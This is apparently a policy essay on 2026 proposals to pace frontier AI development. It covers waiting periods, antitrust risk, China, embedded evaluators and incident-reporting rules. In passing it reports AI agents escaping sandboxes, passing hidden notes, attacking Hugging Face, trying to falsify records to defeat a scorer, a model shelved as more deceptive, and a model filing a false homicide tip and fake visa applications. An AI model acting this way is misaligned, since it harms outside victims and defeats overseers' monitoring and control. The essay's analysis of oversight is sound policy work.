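In his September essay, Amodei proposed pacing AI development, which he distinguished from stopping it. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He hoped the whole industry, and eventually rival governments, would adopt this approach.

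### How pacing differs from a pause

In a pause, everyone stops training models for a while. The open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily stop development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei writes that he still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

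In the sequel, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Two of its five parts, summarised in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), deal directly with speed. Capability thresholds would block a company from training or deploying a stronger model unless its safety and security had improved to match. A waiting period would keep a company from immediately using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

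Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During the 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep up.

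The wait limits how often one model can help to build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 90-day wait about four. Even OpenAI's recent pace, with an Astra model released or scheduled in each of September, October and November, is only about 12 a year. A 14-day wait would therefore hardly constrain anyone at present, but a 60-day wait might.

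The wait also sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days loses *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress. With a 14-day wait, the company would lose seven days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and little more than one if it added 10 percent. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Any single new model presumably adds less speed than all AI help combined, so a 14-day wait today would probably lose less than seven days.

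This is sensible for a speed limit because it slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest. It should also make the rule easier for sceptics to accept. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes one of them, Giansiracusa, as saying, "I don't really see the cause for concern." If he is right, each new model adds little to the speed of research, so the wait would barely slow companies down.

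Other critics think the wait is far too short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving towards a canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading the sequel. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. Amodei says that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it, though nothing obliges the company to do so. Häggström is right that the delay is small, but a company that has learned to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks could presumably do so for two months.

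### What the companies agreed to

The September plan had three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety testers with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China.

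Amodei thought an agreement among developers would need government support, because some useful kinds of coordination are legally risky. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that he wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

Three rivals publicly agreed with him on the day the essay appeared: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI; and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chair of Google DeepMind. Parekh also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Such agreement is rare among these people, but they agreed only on a general direction, and the reported replies contain no speed, threshold or date.

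Altman was the most specific. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act.

OpenAI had published its own version a few days before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI would work with other frontier developers whether or not the government helped. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also quotes him as supporting international approaches to "determining when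 and how development should slow or stop". As stated, this goes further than Amodei, who rejects a general stop.

Altman then explained on X what pacing would mean in practice. He wrote that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because measures such as safety cases and monitoring require resources. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one takes time that researchers could spend improving capabilities, and monitoring uses computing power that could have gone into training.

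In Altman's version, companies slow down because safety work takes up people and machines. Amodei's waiting period would delay a model even if the company had finished its safety work early. Compliance with the waiting period would also be easier to check. An inspector can count 60 days, but can't verify that development is "slower than it otherwise could be", because nobody can observe how fast the company could have gone.

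### Zuckerberg's case against

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join. He argued that each company should make its own technology safe and already has good reasons to. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026). On this view, a company whose agents ignore instructions will lose customers, and one whose agents do damage can expect to be sued.

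Zuckerberg objected to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company choosing to delay on its own. Meta had held back its Muse model for months, as Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports, and he said other companies were free to pause too if they were worried. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, was on the same side and has said that those companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

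Zuckerberg's argument works well for an agent that deletes its owner's files, because the owner notices, complains and switches to a competitor. It applies poorly to the breakouts, because Hugging Face was not a customer that could punish OpenAI by leaving, and customers cannot reject a research model that is never on sale. Lawsuits could in principle protect outsiders, but as Ohm told the senators, the courts have yet to work out how existing law applies to such attacks.

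The Muse delay shows that a company can wait on its own and survive. It would be better evidence if Meta had been defending a narrow lead at the time, because a company in that position has the most to lose by waiting.

### Why each company prefers the others to wait

If two equally advanced developers both delay their next models by six weeks, they stay level and gain six weeks for safety work. If neither delays, they stay level without that extra time. If only one delays, it falls six weeks behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls such a delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cares mainly about its position will therefore go ahead without delay, whatever it expects the other to do.

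Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it would gain by defecting. Felstead adds that each company may also think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. That belief makes the race harder to stop, because people can hold it sincerely. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

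The solution depends on what the companies want. If Altman and Amodei would both rather wait together than be six weeks ahead, each needs only assurance that the other is waiting, which inspectors could provide. If either would rather be ahead, inspectors would only detect the cheating, so the agreement would also need penalties.

An AI company about to list on the stock market has a financial reason not to promise to slow development, because it wants investors to expect fast growth. In *AI safety worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed ahead*, Hof (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's revenue had grown 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, a slowdown that could reduce the valuation at its planned listing from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. If slower growth alone could cost a company half a trillion dollars in valuation, its executives have reason to worry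 about missing a model launch.

Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks this shows the limits of Amodei's sincerity. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is currently winning the race, and that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the company's public listing. OpenAI did delay its listing, saying it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts.

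Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share. Its shares fell below that price in the week before Amodei announced the six-week delay, but on the day of the announcement they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the news. This is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will punish any delay, though it is only one morning's trading and investors may have liked something else in the announcement. Shareholders may think a serious accident would cost them more than a six-week delay.

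### Whether competition law allows an agreement

AI companies that agree to pause development together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider any justification. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a coordinated pause is in form an agreement to stop making and releasing products.

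Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how the pauses are arranged. He works from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. If each company separately hires the same auditor and lets it trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk.

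Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pact work, but they would also make it easier to challenge in court because they help prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were.

Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not protect the companies. When a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient toward carefully monitored pauses in a field with catastrophic risks. Companies would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by state attorneys general that a friendly federal government could not stop.

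On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they claim that a joint slowdown would leave customers with less for their money. Their evidence of an agreement includes the public replies of 12 September and the employees' statement from July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

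Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs' reasoning is much the same as Zuckerberg's. On Felstead's analysis, published before the suit, the weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether there was an agreement. Three executives publicly endorsed an essay, and if each of their companies then slows down as much as it likes, that looks more like separate decisions under public pressure than a pact. The case would become stronger if the companies agreed on actual limits, as Amodei wants.

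The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are already reviewing their guidance on how competitors may work together, and they could reduce the antitrust risk by describing the kinds of safety agreement they would judge by the rule of reason. Congress could remove most of the risk by ordering developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. An exemption for the companies would be quicker, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Felstead wants only a narrow exemption with conditions, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to work could easily move on to discussing prices.

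### How anyone would check

Anthropic said in June that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The same applies to pacing, and some rules are much easier to check than others.

A delay to pretraining is fairly easy to verify. Pretraining a frontier model occupies an enormous number of chips for a long time, so an evaluator who can see the company's computing records would notice if it started early. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because the model already exists and staff may use it for some purposes. An evaluator would need to know which model each research agent was running on and what the research was for. Some research improves both safety and the product, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably.

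The rule also applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so somebody has to decide which models do. OpenAI has proposed measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and Amodei credited OpenAI for the proposal. A shared measure would help, but perplexity could not be the only test, because later training could make a model much better at a dangerous task without greatly improving how well it predicts text.

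All this assumes that the company lets an inspector in and that any violation the inspector finds has consequences. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

### The China argument

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. If American developers waited while Chinese ones continued, the American lead would shrink and might eventually disappear, leaving the most capable AI with an authoritarian rival that has military uses for it. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins."

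Amodei accepts much of this. He warned in his first essay that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a lead that size if Chinese companies kept going and other American companies waited too. The United States could stay ahead after one such delay, but not if it delayed every new model, unless something slowed China down as well. Amodei therefore combines pacing with tighter export controls, which restrict what American technology Chinese companies can buy.

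The first reply to the objection is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. If the danger is real, a runaway model built in either country threatens both, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. This argument is stronger the more likely a loss of control is, and the analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely that is.

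The other reply, from Amodei, is that a mutual slowdown from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but still left each country able to deter the other.

The comparison with nuclear arms control makes the proposal look more workable than it is. Two countries with enough missiles to destroy each other could freeze their arsenals and both feel secure. In AI the United States is ahead, so a limit that slowed both countries equally would tend to preserve its lead. China would also be signing while the United States kept restricting its access to technology. A limit that let China catch up would struggle to win support in Washington. Missiles are also easier to count than training runs, which take place in data centres that do other work too.

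Amodei knows this step is the hardest, and he ranks the possible deals by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder for governments to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at their summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". The two sides set up a channel for talks on the technology's risks and benefits, scheduled the next exchange for November, and agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". According to Amodei, who welcomed the move, the White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

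None of these steps limits what either country may build, so they fall short of even the easiest deal on Amodei's list. A hotline could still help, because a government that sees unknown agents attacking its networks needs to find out quickly whether the other side sent them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

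*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute, objects to the order of events, arguing that rules written by democracies alone will lack legitimacy with everyone else who bears the risk. It recommends giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a broader body that works with the United Nations. It also recommends borrowing inspection methods from arms control, where rivals had to make them work despite distrusting each other. Negotiating this would take years, but Amodei forecast a dangerous swarm in 6 to 12 months.

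### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to go much further than pacing, which would slow companies' progress toward superintelligence. Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit superintelligence outright. Anyone who agrees with Häggström that the driver has to stop the car will consider pacing irrelevant.

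A statutory ban has advantages over an agreement. It would bind every American developer at the same time, so none would lose ground to a more reckless domestic rival, and companies would not risk violating the Sherman Act by obeying it.

A ban on superintelligence is hard to define because it would have to stop companies before they built it. Regulators would need a threshold they can measure, and developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce. A threshold set too low would forbid useful systems that pose little danger. If self-improvement is as fast as Amodei fears, one set too high might leave very little time to react. The China argument also applies fully to a ban, since Congress cannot bind Chinese companies.

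### What the companies did in the autumn

Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a sandbox again the previous weekend. Two days later, news emerged that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

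In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, all stronger than the models the companies were selling in September. Other companies showed even less sign of restraint. Hof found in October that developers from Nvidia to Meta were pushing ahead with new models.

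Both executives had said that progress would continue, so the releases are consistent with their statements. Shelving GPT-6.1 fits Altman's definition of pacing quite well, because OpenAI accepted a delay when a model failed its tests. But a company that cared only about its reputation might also hold back a deceptive model and ship a better one a month or so later, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive OpenAI had.

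Anthropic's measures of 30 November are closer to pacing as Amodei defines it. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests.

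These steps involve sacrifices for Anthropic. Moving staff out of capabilities research may matter more than the six-week pause in releases, because it slows that research for as long as they stay away. Anthropic had just released new models and completed its listing, so the pause hurt the company less than it would have in October. Amodei calls the steps experiments, and the company can end them when it likes.

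So far Anthropic has acted alone, which the theory of the race predicts a company will avoid. Amodei explains the decision by describing a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI quickly matched the promise on embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also echoed the call for guardrails on the day Anthropic announced its delay, but it is much easier to support rules than to postpone a model. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January, when the company will also know whether any of its rivals has waited.

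## Outside inspection and incident reporting

Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for 14 days, but the public cannot verify that it does. Two safeguards would let outsiders see more: embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies and look for problems themselves, and incident-reporting rules, which would require developers to tell the authorities about problems they have found.

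### Why testers want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model may also do its worst damage inside the company developing it, long before customers see it. Safety also depends partly on things that testing a model cannot show, such as whether the company's monitors cover every system and how staff respond to a warning.

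The July events support this. Most of the agents ran on a model that would never have had a pre-release test, and OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after an alert in June.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. They would also talk directly to employees, so they could learn about problems nobody had written down.

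An earlier trial shows why the access has to continue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The period under assessment ended on 16 March, before OpenAI's agents first tried to get out through the package store on 8 May.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

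METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

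Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want to know how the company uses AI to speed up research. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Even so, METR's access let it learn something the public could not. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's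 public statement was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound further below two than the company's own estimate did.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would take part:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
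- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

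These are useful subjects, and no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The limits on talking to employees are probably the most serious. Apollo's team may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

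According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the evaluators can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to interview employees, which helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

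OpenAI can also ask for redactions, though in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anything Transluce discovered about the research model behind the July attack would therefore reach the committee but not the public.

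EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work in one of the pilots. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said the company treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The narrower scope might leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

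Apollo could say all this because it had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". It makes it harder for a company to present a narrow inspection as a broad one, though it doesn't give an evaluator any more access.

### When a company picks its own inspector

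OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That criterion is easier to apply to some evaluators than to others. Like METR in its July investigation, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Accenture's business, by contrast, includes helping companies and governments deploy AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent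 evaluation.

Goodfire's independence is also questionable. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an inspector that recently discussed a sale to the company it inspects would not usually be considered disinterested.

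The concerns about METR go beyond money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

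The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, though METR's record suggests that they have not silenced it. It published the evidence that OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify records, and it corrected the impression left by Anthropic's August figure. Outsiders cannot see whether METR has softened anything else, which is why auditors have to avoid such ties.

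In mid-2026, before any of these arrangements began, Anthropic proposed a partial remedy, a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Evaluators would have less to gain by pleasing a developer that could not choose them, and ratings would give them a reason to be thorough.

There is good evidence from another industry that outside inspection can work. In 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists published an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

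AI evaluation lacks two things that helped in Gujarat: a supply of interchangeable auditors and measurements that someone else can repeat. So few organisations can do evaluations that METR is inside both companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. A body that rated evaluators would have the same difficulty, since it would have to judge whether their evaluations were good.

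Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to get round this by having the developer state specific safety claims for the evaluator to verify or falsify. The OpenAI pilot has four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear case would disprove that claim, but proving it is much harder because an evaluator who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. A rating system could at least record which evaluators missed incidents that were discovered later.

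Hugging Face has asked to take part in the inspections, and Anthropic said in October that the two companies were in early discussions. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, so it is unlikely to favor AI developers. But it hosts open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so it would have a commercial interest, and Anthropic would have grounds to restrict what it saw. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

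Each added evaluator also gives thieves another possible way into a developer's systems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it regarded both events as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR now has employee-like access to two frontier developers, which makes it a more attractive target than it was in the spring.

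### What a company has to report, and how soon

An embedded evaluator can help uncover what a company does not know or does not want to disclose. A reporting rule depends on what the company already knows, so it has to define an incident, specify who receives the report and set a deadline.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

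New York's limit is stricter than California's ordinary one, but the definition of an incident matters more than either limit. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. None of the year's known breakouts fits either description.

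The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify because hundreds of agents tried to defeat a scorer they thought was checking their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is not a safety control. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, so he would have good reason to say the attack showed a greater risk.

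Congress had set no comparable deadline. OpenAI's September plan included national rules for reporting incidents, but in the meantime companies used their own definitions. The same month, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That phrase is very broad, and OpenAI decided for itself which behaviour to include.

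### Anthropic's October disclosure

The closest thing to a federal rule came out of a dispute over how long Anthropic had waited to report incidents. In addition to the false homicide tip of 18 July, the company found that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody broke into its systems. The White House was among the other organisations affected, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

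Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and found the homicide tip on the 28th. Amodei attended a White House meeting around the same time. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, was already describing his critics' preparations for a dinner there on the 27th. The Philadelphia police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic told federal officials on 8 October and published its report late on 9 October.

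Officials complained that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". The company answered that it had reported the incidents once its reviews were complete.

The complaint is strongest if Amodei knew about the incidents when he met the officials and did not tell them. But the meeting and the discoveries were so close together that he may have known a lot, only that a review was under way, or nothing.

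Anthropic had some reason to finish its reviews before publishing, since it had to retract its July explanation of its first incidents after six weeks. But a company can tell a victim what happened before it understands why. The police needed to know that a tip was false, and the State Department needed to know which applications to discard. Anthropic could have told them within a day or two and published its analysis later, so its answer justifies the report's date better than the delay in warning the agencies.

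Counting from 28 September, New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 1 October and California's 15-day deadline on 13 October. Anthropic called the police on 7 October, which would have been too late for New York but in time for California. Neither deadline applied, because New York's law was not yet in force and a false tip that injured nobody falls well outside California's definition.

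Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who complained about the delay. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first 72 days.

Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that handles dealings with AI companies, responded with an instruction to the whole industry. They said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They also expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place to prevent a repetition. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," their statement said (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

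This is worded more strictly than either state law, but its enforcement is much weaker. "Immediately" is shorter than 72 hours, and "incidents involving their models" could cover any of the year's cases, even if no one was hurt. But as Curi and colleagues point out, the statement did not say what would happen to a company that didn't comply. By contrast, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

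The statement also didn't say how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Agents in testing get around small restrictions all the time, and if companies have to report every case, the government will receive more reports than anyone can read. If they have to report only serious cases, they must first decide which ones are serious, and that takes time. A short first notice to the victim and the government, followed by a fuller report after the investigation, would solve most of these problems. It would also have answered the main objection to what Anthropic did.

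If a duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic found its four hacking incidents by searching its own records, and it got bad publicity each time. A rival that searched less would have looked safer. A reporting rule therefore needs either to require companies to monitor for incidents or to enable someone else to look for them.

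### Which breakouts would have come to light sooner

An embedded evaluator would have had the most to find at OpenAI, where agents were leaving each other notes two months before the main attack. An evaluator who heard about the notes, or about the takeover of the package store, would have had weeks to ask about them. OpenAI's staff saw the same signs and did not grasp their importance, so an outsider might have missed it too. But the staff were trying to keep a test running, while an outsider's only job would have been to look for misbehaviour.

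The current pilots would have given the evaluators a smaller chance of finding the early notes. METR could have found them in its assessment if they appeared in the training run OpenAI selected for it. Apollo's team might have heard about them from an employee on the approved list, but could not have published anything without evidence of its own or confirmation from OpenAI.

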